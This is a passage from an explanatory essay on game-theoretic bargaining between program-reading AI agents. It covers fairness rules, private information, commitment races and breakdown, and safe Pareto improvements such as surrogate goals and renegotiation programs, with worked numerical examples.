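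| Rule | What it maximises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | (4, 1) |
| Nash | The product of the gains | (3, 1.5), by tossing a coin |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of the two gains | (2, 2) |

Player 1 does best under the utilitarian rule and player 2 under the egalitarian one. Each can defend its preferred rule with a respectable principle, but if both insist, they get nothing.

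Shared principles can at least narrow the range of agreements. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two possible agreements are (15, 10) and (1, 11), and argue that no impartial rule, meaning one that treats the players interchangeably, would choose (1, 11). This depends partly on how utilities are scaled. If we multiply player 2's utility by 20, the sum is 215 for the first agreement and 221 for the second, so a rule that maximizes the sum would choose (1, 11). Nash's product is higher for (15, 10) on any scale.

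Requiring that the rule not depend on the scale of the agents' utilities would also settle the (4, 1) game. This rules out the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both pick (3, 1.5). But those two rules disagree in the version of the four-round game where agent 2 loses an option. If each agent there judges fairness by the rule it prefers, agent 1's fair point is (12.76, 10.86) and agent 2's is (12, 12). Under Armstrong's proposal, each agent gets what the other thinks is fair for it, so they end up at (12, 10.86), which is inside the frontier even though both rules are efficient.

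Stastny and colleagues also tested the problem by training agents separately and then pairing them, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric games with several fair-looking agreements, they did slightly worse if they had the same rule for choosing among the agreements and much worse if they had different rules. In a game about collecting coins, some agents punished a partner for trying to follow a different impartial rule, which they mistook for cheating.

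As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of rules. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again at random from its own set. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts two rules will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. They regard this as a basic trade-off, in which agents that are more flexible about fairness are easier to exploit. Agent 1 faced the same choice over (9, 14), except that its partner demanded a particular payoff rather than a rule.

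### Bargaining over the rule

Choosing a rule is therefore another bargaining problem, with its own frontier and disagreement point. One response, which Diffractor suggested for games with several ROSE outcomes, is to bargain again. This works well in the four-round game, where each agent gets 11⅓ in its worst of the three outcomes. If both agents commit to (11⅓, 11⅓) as the new disagreement point, they have much less left to argue about. Applying the rule again raises this point to about (11.89, 11.89), and each repetition shrinks the remaining dispute to a sixth of its size. The agents could stop after a few repetitions and lose almost nothing.

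A commenter asked what would prevent an obstinate player from threatening the whole deal to win the last small share of the gains. Diffractor answered that agents can at least make sure such a player gains nothing by it. A more basic limitation is that the procedure relies on both agents already accepting the ROSE value as the rule for every round. If one wants to choose the rule by Nash's method and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they still disagree, now about how to choose the rule.

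Agents may not need to bargain over which rule to use if one rule stands out. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky hopes that the incentives he describes will lead everyone to respect a "Galactic Schelling Point" for fairness. Kalai and Kalai also offer their value as a natural focal point among the many equilibria that folk theorems allow. Earlier theories support this proposal because they reached the same formula from different starting points, which makes it more likely that others will too.

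This is most convincing when the game is symmetric, as the four-round game is. It would be odd for either agent there to propose a rule that didn't lead to (12, 12), and symmetry even singles out (12, 12) from the three ROSE outcomes. But few real bargains are symmetric, and removing just one option made Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give different outcomes. Where agents can pay each other and the theories do converge, they converge on a rule that rewards threats, so an agent with little power to harm others has a good reason to reject it.

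Agents can also try to change each other's standards. Suppose they follow Armstrong's proposal, with (12, 12) as agent 1's fair point and (10.5, 13) as agent 2's, so they are due to get (10.5, 12). If each moved its standard halfway towards the other's, they would get (11.25, 12.5), which is better for both. But Armstrong saw this kind of negotiation as open to blackmail, since agent 2 loses nothing by adopting a harsher standard. If agent 2 threatens to adopt (9, 14) unless both settle on (9.75, 13.5), agent 1 gets 9.75 by giving in and only 9 by refusing.

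An agent can protect itself by setting its standard without regard to its partner and ignoring any standard the partner has adopted as a threat. Reading the partner's program may help it recognise such a standard. But if agent 1 never adjusts its standard in response to agent 2's, it also gives up the honest compromise at (11.25, 12.5). If it does adjust, it has to tell whether agent 2 sincerely holds a demanding standard or adopted it to gain an advantage, and agent 2 can write that standard into its program before the two meet. *Safe Pareto improvements* avoid this problem by leaving the agents' standards as they are and changing only what happens when those standards conflict.

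## Why can bargaining still break down when agents can verify each other?

Agents that can read each other's programs can still make incompatible demands, because every agent has to commit to a program at some point and may do so before it knows what the other has chosen. If their standards of fairness conflict, they seem well placed to notice in time for one of them to give some ground, which could still lead to a deal. Such agents may also be able to prove facts that people can only assert, which would remove one of the most common reasons bargaining fails.

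### What private information costs

In the earlier example of the used car, both sides knew that it was worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Bargaining is harder if each knows only their own figure. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some worthwhile sales must then fail. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose valuations come independently from continuous distributions with overlapping ranges, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. No trading rule can meet all four of these conditions:

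- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Both sides do best by reporting their valuations truthfully.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the sale puts in money.

Dropping the second condition wouldn't help. For any procedure in which the two agents bluff, there is an equivalent one in which they report truthfully and the rule selects the outcome their bluffs would have produced.

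A buyer who understates the car's value pays less whenever the sale goes ahead, and loses only sales that would have brought the buyer little. The seller has the same reason to overstate it. To make honesty the best choice for both, a rule would in effect have to give each of them the whole gain from the sale, which would require twice the gain the sale creates.

Suppose each side thinks the other's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10,000. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the car at $8,000 offers about $6,167 and a seller who values it at $5,000 asks about $5,833, so they trade at $6,000. But a seller who values it at $6,000 asks $6,500 and keeps it, although selling to the same buyer would have created $2,000 of value. They trade only if the buyer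 values the car at least $2,500 more than the seller does, and on average they lose about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule achieves larger average gains in this case.

### Why two countries might fight

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon studied a similar puzzle about war. War destroys value, so both countries should prefer some division of the disputed territory to fighting. Fearon's explanations for why rational leaders might still fight include their inability to make binding promises and their incentive to misrepresent private information, such as how strong their armies are.

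Binding programs make promises credible, but private information can still cause bargaining to break down. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 proposes a division of some territory and country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 would win with probability 30% if its army is weak and 70% if it is strong, so its expected payoff from war is 20 if weak and 60 if strong. Country 1 can't tell whether country 2 is weak or strong, but thinks there is a one in four chance that it is strong.

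If country 1 offers 60, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 80, while a strong one fights and leaves country 1 with an expected 20. The low offer gives country 1 an average of 65, so it makes that offer and accepts the risk of war. If war follows, country 1 gets 20 and country 2 gets 60, although both would have been better off with a division of 30 and 70.

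A strong country 2 could invite inspectors in to prove its strength. Economists have found that when parties can prove such facts, they often all end up disclosing them. The strongest disclose first, then the next strongest, until everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. But in this example the inspectors would also learn which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 won't attack at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew where to strike. If a sneak attack would reduce country 2's payoff by 30, even an offer of 70 would leave it with only 40 after an inspection. It expects 60 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

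### Disclosing on conditions

Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each agent decide what to disclose after reading the other's commitments. Country 2's program lets the inspectors in only if country 1's program rules out a sneak attack and commits to an agreed division. For example, country 1 might get 80 and country 2 get 20 if country 2 is weak, and 30 and 70 if it is strong. Country 1's average then rises from 65 to 67.5, a strong country 2 gets 70 instead of 60, and a weak one gets 20 as before. If country 1 submits any other program, country 2 discloses nothing and fights, which leaves country 1 with an average of 50.

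Their general result extends the folk theorem to agents with private information. Any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium if it gives every agent at least its security level, whatever that agent's private information. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered agents that can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's private information. They can sustain only outcomes where nobody gains by lying, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that this can rule out efficiency. Verification removes this restriction because a weak country can't pass for a strong one under inspection.

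Agents' ability to withhold their information from anyone who breaks the agreement is important because a punishment may work only while its target lacks that information, as is the case with country 2's punishment. In earlier work, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes used devices that disclose information unconditionally, which leaves the punisher exposed and makes fewer outcomes possible.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's programs avoid waiting for each other forever in the same way as Cooper and colleagues' simulations. With a small probability ε, they disclose and cooperate without checking the other program, and a shared random signal makes them skip the check at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but can gain at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

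The result also requires that the agents agree on how likely each possible state of affairs is, share a source of randomness, and can't fake a disclosure. Disclosures about an army are harder to fake than disclosures about how much a person values a car, because nobody can inspect the person's valuation. A program whose preferences are written in its code might be able to prove even its valuations.

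An agent that shows its code may also reveal its private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code that holds private facts. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something its owner's program has withheld. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that differently built commitments may be incompatible. Di Giovanni and Clifton accept much of this. They present their framework as an ideal that no institution or AI system met at the time, and they doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

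Even if all of these conditions hold, the countries need to agree on a division. If country 2 is strong, both prefer peace to war whenever country 1 gets more than 20 and less than 40. Country 1's program might insist on 38 for itself and country 2's on 70 for itself. Each program would then treat the other as a breach and carry out its punishment. The countries would go to war even though either could have proved everything the other wanted to know.

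### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues study this remaining problem in a game without private information. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, and each assistant chooses one of three slots. If the assistants choose the same slot, the two people meet and receive payoffs of (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2 or (1, 1) for slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0.

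Each player submits a program that can read the other's. A *rigid* program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. An *adaptive* program gives way if the other program is rigid and otherwise chooses its owner's favourite. The payoffs between these programs are as follows.

| | Player 2 rigid | Player 2 adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 rigid** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 adaptive** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

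When the players can read each other's code, their dispute over which slot to choose becomes a dispute over which program adapts. Each player wants its own program to be rigid and the other's to adapt. Two adaptive programs also fail to coordinate, because each detects that the other isn't rigid and chooses its owner's favourite slot.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2's program is adaptive with probability *r* and rigid otherwise. A rigid program then earns player 1 an average of 3*r*. Any other program earns player 1 at most 1, because both of player 2's possible programs would choose slot 2 against that program. Player 1 should therefore choose a rigid program if *r* is more than one-third. If it puts *r* at 80%, for example, it expects 2.4 from a rigid program and at most 1 from any other. Player 2 holds the same belief about player 1, so it also chooses a rigid program, and both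 players get 0.

Player 1 has a reason for its belief, since an adaptive program looks like a sensible choice for player 2. It gets player 2 its favourite slot if player 1 simply gives way, and still gets it a meeting if player 1 is rigid. Player 1 might then consider that player 2 could reason the same way and submit a rigid program. If that persuades player 1 to give way and choose slot 2, the same thought may persuade player 2 to choose slot 1, and they miss each other again. Further reasoning doesn't help if both players take the same number of steps and then both insist or both give way.

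### Equilibrium among mistaken beliefs

DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse such games with *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's program is the best one given what that player believes about the other. If β₁ is player 1's probability distribution over player 2's possible programs, its program *p*₁\* must satisfy

E[*U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂)] ≥ E[*U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂)]

for every program *p*₁ it could submit, where E is the average over programs *p*₂ drawn from β₁. Player 2's program must meet the same condition under its own beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong. In the Scheduling Game, both players thought an adaptive program likely and both met a rigid one.

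Two rigid programs aren't a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 could get 1 instead of 0 by choosing slot 2. A rigid program paired with an adaptive one is a Nash equilibrium, whichever player is rigid. So the players in the example are playing their parts in different Nash equilibria. Assuming a Nash equilibrium from the start rules out this mistake, because it means assuming that the players' expectations are compatible.

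One defence of Nash equilibrium is that each rational player can work out what the other will do by imagining itself in the other's place. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni cites the economist David Pearce's 1984 reply that this assumes there is only one rational choice. If several choices are reasonable, each player can respond perfectly to a choice that the other didn't make. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, where agents can predict others in their own cluster but not those in other clusters.

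Players might also learn from experience what to expect of each other, and some theorems show rational learning leading to Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that an agent's past choices may be a poor guide, because the agent made those choices with different beliefs about others, often with less at stake, and has been revising its beliefs since. This argument is convincing for a single, very important negotiation, but less so for scheduling assistants that arrange thousands of meetings and could settle into a convention, such as taking turns.

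Subjective equilibrium has the opposite weakness of allowing a great many outcomes, because a player can hold almost any belief. The Scheduling Game therefore shows that bargaining between two rational players can break down even when they have full access to each other's code, but not how often it would. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is weaker than Nash equilibrium, but they use it because they want results that hold for a wide range of beliefs.

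### Committing before seeing

The players in the Scheduling Game submit their programs simultaneously, but real agents don't have to. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops this assumption. Before bargaining begins, each agent can bind itself to a program or part of one, prepare by thinking or developing new abilities, and choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. A commitment may take time to become visible.

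A delay in verification can be enough to make bargaining break down. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can verify the other's commitment immediately, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%.

A system might not want to wait, even though it seems that waiting would prevent this. DiGiovanni explains why using two agents, Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before he chooses his own. Alice may reason that an agent that looks first probably does so to fit in with her demands. She then has a reason to include a clause that demands more if Bob has looked. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he has visited it.

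Suppose a clash would leave Alice and Bob each with the equivalent of 20% of the resource. If Bob looks at Alice's program first, she demands 60% and he takes 40%. If he locks in a demand for 60% without looking, he gets 60% if her program accommodates him and 20% if she has also locked in 60%. Let *q* be Bob's estimate of the probability that she has locked in 60%. By committing blindly, he expects to get 60 − 40*q* percent on average, which is more than 40% if *q* is below one-half. If Alice makes the same estimate about Bob, both commit blindly and each ends up with 20%.

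An agent may even avoid information on purpose. Alice might want to follow a sophisticated program that she can't yet commit to. Meanwhile, Bob could commit to a high demand, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can discourage him by refusing to look at his commitments until her own is ready, since he can't influence her with something she doesn't see. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might also refuse to look at hers.

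### Would a promise to back down help?

Bob's program could instead demand 60% and accept whatever is left if the two demands clash. Against a partner committed to demanding 60%, this gets him 40% instead of 20%. But Alice can see this fallback in Bob's program, which gives her a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni gives an example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Against this program, Bob's fallback gets him nothing.

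Bob could promise to accept no less than 50%. He would then get half from Alice's program, but he would again clash with any partner that has locked in 60%. Being willing to accept less would avoid more clashes but invite others to claim more. Whether he should make the promise depends on which kind of partner he expects to meet, as did his earlier decision about whether to look.

DiGiovanni prefers this kind of comparison to explanations in which Bob "doesn't want to be exploited" or wants to punish unfair demands. They leave out why holding firm would serve Bob better than giving way. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 was rigid because it expected a payoff of 2.4 instead of 1, and it needed no view about fairness to see this.

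Agents that reason alike might avoid the problem. If Alice is sure that Bob's choice will mirror hers, she can ignore the possibility that she demands 60% and he concedes, and demanding half is better for her than a clash. If two players in the Scheduling Game were sure of this, they would each get at least 1 by choosing slot 3. DiGiovanni's doubts about such similarity apply here too, since two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have seen different things before they chose their programs.

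These arguments don't imply that breakdown is inevitable or that risking it is always rational, and DiGiovanni rejects both claims. But each way of avoiding breakdown has a drawback that an agent will refuse to accept if it holds certain beliefs about its partner.

### Does it help to be known for resisting?

In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which appeared in April 2026, a defender of Samin's rule of randomly refusing unfair demands argued that clever agents would solve this problem without special mechanisms. On this view, a partner that responds sensibly to the rule will ask for a fair share, and even one that doesn't will usually get a deal. The defender also argued that who commits first doesn't matter, because nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that follows the rule.

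DiGiovanni replied that this assumes knowledge the threatener may not have had. Bob gains nothing by threatening Alice if he knows her policy. But he may have committed to his demand earlier, when he expected her to follow a different policy, and he can no longer change it by the time he learns her actual one.

Suppose Alice considers an even split fair, Bob has locked in a demand for 60%, and each gets 20% if they clash. Under the rule, Alice accepts with probability (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or three-quarters. Bob then expects 50%, the same as if he had asked for half, so the defender is right that an informed Bob gains nothing by demanding more. Alice expects 35%, and they clash one time in four.

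Now suppose Bob has to commit before he knows whom he will meet. If he believes that more than three-quarters of agents accept any demand, demanding 60% looks profitable to him even if everyone else always refuses. The true share may be close to zero, but that won't deter him if he doesn't know it when he commits.

The defender could answer that a demand made in the hope of meeting a pushover is still a threat, and that Alice shouldn't reward it. That is a good reason for her to keep resisting, since partners that do learn her policy will then treat her fairly. But resisting doesn't prevent the clash with a Bob who is already committed. It also doesn't help if each agent sincerely believes it is entitled to 60%, because neither then sees its own demand as a threat, and each expects a reasonable partner to accept it.

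The defender's argument shows that resisting is a good policy against partners that can predict it, but DiGiovanni's shows that resisting can't guarantee peace with partners that are unable to predict it. How often such partners will turn up depends on agents' beliefs, which neither argument settles. If resistance became common and widely known, few agents would commit expecting their partner to give in. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

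## Can agents recover the lost value without rewarding aggressive demands?

Agents that have locked in incompatible demands can't avoid a clash, but they may be able to make it less damaging. However, a less damaging clash can encourage larger demands, just as agents claimed more when they expected to improve (10, 11) after agreeing on it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to all the agents' strategies that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The usual approach lets the agents bargain exactly as they would have and changes only what happens when bargaining fails.

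### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain well. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. If both demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war, but if both demand it through their leaders, there is no war. However, a country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and the only open question is which will demand the desert.

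The parliaments could settle the dispute by lottery, but each would compare the lottery with what it expects its commission to achieve. If both expect to win the desert, no lottery will satisfy both. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead have each parliament instruct its commission not to raise an army and to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were as bad as war. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones.

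Each commission still chooses between demanding and refraining, and its payoffs are the same as before in every case, so it should make the same choice. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it through their leaders, and the countries quarrel instead of fighting. The second instruction keeps the bargaining unchanged. Without it, a commission would have less to fear from a clash and so more reason to demand the desert.

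To state this exactly, let Π(*G*) be the outcome if the commissions play a game *G*. The parliaments don't know what Π(*G*) is. A game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*))

for every player *i* with certainty. The proof for the desert needs two assumptions. The commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't affect their play. They also play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the utilities. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to other choices between games, such as comparing two sets of rules that each have several equilibria.

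### An improvement that one side can make alone

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe an improvement that requires only one player to commit. In their example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and the robots work better if they choose the same one. Robot 2 manages a shared resource and can control access tightly or leave it open. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or use it as intended. Stealing is better for player 1 whatever robot 2 does, so robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both robots down.

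If player 1 commits its robot not to steal, robot 2 can leave access open. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the payoffs, with player 1's first.

| Projects chosen | Theft and tight control | No theft and open access |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Robot 1 chooses 1, robot 2 chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 chooses 2, robot 2 chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
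| Both choose project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain in every row, but the commitment could also change which row they end up in. By default, if robot 2 chooses project 2, robot 1 gets 2 by joining it and 1 by choosing project 1. With no theft, robot 1 gets 3 either way, so it no longer has a reason to join project 2. Player 1 therefore also instructs its robot to choose a project as if its payoffs were still 4, 1, 1 and 2. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so robot 2 needs no such instruction.

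### Surrogate goals

An agent can also limit the damage from threats by giving a threatener something harmless to target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term *surrogate goal* in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

Suppose one hot-dog vendor threatens to spoil $30 worth of another's stock unless the other pays. The second vendor could make itself care about a worthless paper flag exactly as much as it cares about $30 worth of stock. The first vendor can now threaten the flag instead and is just as likely to get its money. If the second vendor refuses and the first carries out the threat, the flag is torn but the stock survives, so the second vendor has lost nothing by the standards it had before it adopted the new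 goal.

The first vendor needs a reason to switch targets, so tearing the flag should be slightly easier for it than spoiling the stock. The second vendor also has to give in equally readily to both threats. If the second vendor resists more when the flag is threatened, the first will go back to threatening the stock, and if it resists less, it will attract more threats. A surrogate goal therefore reduces the harm when a threat is carried out, without making blackmail less profitable.

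### A program that renegotiates

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments coordinate on the new instructions without estimating probabilities. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether an agent that has beliefs about its partner and wants the highest expected payoff would choose a safe Pareto improvement on its own.

They study *renegotiation programs*, which have two parts. The default program is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. The renegotiation function replaces outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players, and in at least one case better for one of them. The program runs as follows:

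1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, work out the outcome that the two default programs would reach against each other.
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to that outcome and compare the results.
4. If the results match, play this player's part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play this player's part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, run the default program against it.

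Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game put a rigid program inside a renegotiation program that replaces a missed meeting with slot 3. They then get (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), without changing their original demands.

If both players turn their programs into renegotiation programs with the same renegotiation function, the result is always a safe Pareto improvement (Proposition 1 in the paper), meaning that neither player is worse off, whatever the original programs were. This follows directly from the definitions, since the function never replaces an outcome with one that is worse for either player.

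### Would each player choose to renegotiate?

A player might not make a change on its own even if it would help both players, because showing a willingness to renegotiate might weaken that player's position. Proposition 2 shows that it doesn't if each player is certain that the others won't punish renegotiation. That is, when two programs don't end up renegotiating with each other, the other player's program responds to a renegotiation program just as it would to the default program inside it.

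If the partner's program doesn't renegotiate, it responds as it would have to the default, so renegotiating doesn't change player 1's payoff. The payoff is also unchanged if the partner would renegotiate to a different outcome. If both would renegotiate to the same outcome, player 1 does at least as well as before. Renegotiating is therefore never worse against any partner that player 1 considers possible, so it can't lower player 1's expected payoff. The proposition also assumes that a player renegotiates when it expects the same payoff either way.

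Player 1's expected payoff from a plain rigid program is 2.4 when there is an 80% chance of meeting an adaptive partner. If the other 20% of partners are rigid but would renegotiate to slot 3, player 1 can raise its expected payoff to 2.6 by renegotiating too.

DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a player would punish a program for a feature that doesn't affect how the program treats that player. That is reasonable if the player's own program responds to behaviour, but less so if it compares code. In their example, the adaptive program accepts Slot 1 only if the other program's code is exactly "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with that line as its default has different code, so the adaptive program would demand Slot 2, and Player 1's average would fall from 2.4 to 0.2. For the proposition to apply, the adaptive program has to read the renegotiation program's default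 and respond to that.

### Choosing among improvements

The two players also have to agree on an improvement. If player 1's function replaces a missed meeting with (3, 1) and player 2's replaces it with (1, 3), the results don't match and both players still get 0. This looks like the original bargaining problem again, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call it the *SPI selection problem* (SPI stands for "safe Pareto improvement").

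DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the default. If the two sets overlap, a *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Otherwise, the default stands.

Suppose player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and player 2 accepts any outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The best outcome they both accept is (1, 1). If player 2 also accepted (3, 1), the selection function would pick that instead, since it is better for player 1 and no worse for player 2. Player 1 can therefore accept a poor outcome with a stubborn partner without giving up its favourite outcome with a more generous partner.

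This doesn't work for every set. Suppose player 1 accepts (2, 0.8), which a lottery can produce, and is considering also accepting (1, 1). Against a partner that accepts only (1, 1), this would raise player 1's payoff from 0 to 1. But against a partner that accepts both, the selection function might pick (1, 1), which would lower player 1's payoff from 2 to 1. Player 1's set therefore has to depend on the partner's program and include (1, 1) only where this helps.

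The players still have to use the same selection function, but they have little reason to disagree about which one. If they would reach an outcome under one function, they can also reach it under another by narrowing their sets to that outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing a function to agreeing on a programming language.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The *Pareto meet minimum* is the payoff pair that gives each agent the lowest payoff it receives at any outcome on the frontier. If *E* is the set of outcomes on the frontier, agent *i*'s part of it is

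min over *a* in *E* of *u*ᵢ(*a*).

In the Scheduling Game, the frontier is the line from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Each player's lowest payoff on this line is 1, which player 1 gets at (1, 3) and player 2 gets at (3, 1). The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which is also what they get from meeting at slot 3. Armstrong's rule gives the same outcome if each player claims that its own favourite point on the frontier is fair.

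The term comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied players who talk before a game. He showed that in bargaining problems these players get at least this much if they correctly anticipate each other's strategies. The guarantee fails if their expectations can be wrong, which is the case that matters for two players who have each submitted a rigid program.

DiGiovanni and colleagues restore the guarantee by having each player add certain outcomes to its set. If the players would otherwise end up at an outcome *a*, player 1 adds every outcome that satisfies two conditions:

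- Player 1 gets at least as much as it would at *a*, and at least its Pareto meet minimum.
- Player 2 gets exactly what it would at *a*, or its Pareto meet minimum if that is higher.

Player 2 does the same with the roles exchanged. If they would otherwise fail to agree and end up at (0, 0), player 1 adds the line from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds the line from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The lines meet only at (1, 1).

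The proposal tries to protect a player from exploitation by ensuring that its opponent never gets more from a clash than from conceding everything. If player 2 conceded everything, the outcome would be (3, 1) and player 2 would get 1, the same as it gets at every outcome player 1 has added. If player 1 also added (2, 2), player 2 would have a reason to remove (3, 1) from its own set and hold out for (2, 2).

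### Why both players get at least the minimum

By Theorem 3, if a subjective equilibrium leaves some player with less than its Pareto meet minimum, both players can extend their sets in this way and then get at least their minimum. Each program is still a best choice under the same beliefs.

The theorem needs two assumptions about punishment. First, programs that never renegotiate must treat a program that announces sets as they would treat its default. Second, if player 1 extends its set, player 2's set may change in response only by adding some of the outcomes that player 1 added. The selection function must also be transitive, meaning that if the players add only outcomes that are at least as good for both of them as its previous choice, its new choice must also be at least as good for both.

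The proof again covers each partner that player 1 thinks possible. If the partner accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts some, the overlap gains only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one they would have reached, so player 1 can't end up worse off. The same argument applies to player 2. Once both have extended their sets, neither can get less than its minimum. If one did, both sets would include the added outcomes for that result, and those always have a point in common that gives both players at least their minimum. The selection function would then have picked something at least as good.

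The players don't need to agree in advance on a particular improvement or have correct beliefs about what the others will demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the result for any number of players. As with Proposition 2, the theorem shows only that extending the set does no harm. Indifferent players also have to choose the larger set.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The value of the guarantee depends on where the frontier ends. In Samin's game of Chicken, the efficient outcomes run from (−1, 5) to (5, −1), so the Pareto meet minimum is (−1, −1). This is much better for two drivers who would otherwise crash and get −100 each. They could get −1 each on average through a lottery with about a 3% chance of a crash and, otherwise, a coin toss to decide who swerves.

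In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the frontier runs from (0, 20) to (20, 0), so each agent's minimum on it is 0. The theorem adds nothing here because each agent can already secure 8 by defecting. It also adds nothing for Alice and Bob, who each get the equivalent of 20% of the resource when their demands clash. Their minimums are zero too, since one possible efficient outcome gives Alice everything and another gives Bob everything.

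When agents are dividing something that could go entirely to either of them, the guarantee therefore protects them only from conflicts that are worse than surrender. That protection would matter a great deal if the alternative were a doomsday device, but it doesn't secure either agent any share of what they are dividing.

Even where the Pareto meet minimum is worth having, the agents may get hardly any more. Proposition 5 applies to games that aren't zero-sum, where lotteries are available and no two agents can get their best payoff at the same time. The agents can renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds and are assumed to make some progress in each. Even so, for any margin, however small, there are beliefs under which they end up within that margin of the minimum.

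Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game have ten rounds, and each expects the other to concede almost everything by the last one. Each then does best to concede as little as possible, say 0.001 per round. They finish at (1.01, 1.01), although a coin toss between their favourite slots would have given them an average of 2 each. Both made progress in every round and acted sensibly given their expectations.

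### Does the cushion raise demands?

Theorem 3 takes the players' default programs as given, but a player that expects a softer landing may choose a more aggressive default. In the Scheduling Game without renegotiation, a rigid program is worth choosing only if the chance *r* of meeting an adaptive partner is more than one-third. If a missed meeting brings 1 instead of 0, the rigid program earns

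3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*,

which is more than the 1 from giving way whenever *r* is above zero.

Suppose player 1 puts *r* at 20%. Without the fallback, a rigid program would earn player 1 an average of 0.6, so player 1 chooses slot 2 and gets 1. With the fallback, a rigid program would earn an average of 1.4, so player 1 insists on slot 1. If player 2 is also rigid, the outcome is (1, 1) instead of (1, 3), and player 2 has lost two units by agreeing to a fallback for a clash that would not have happened otherwise.

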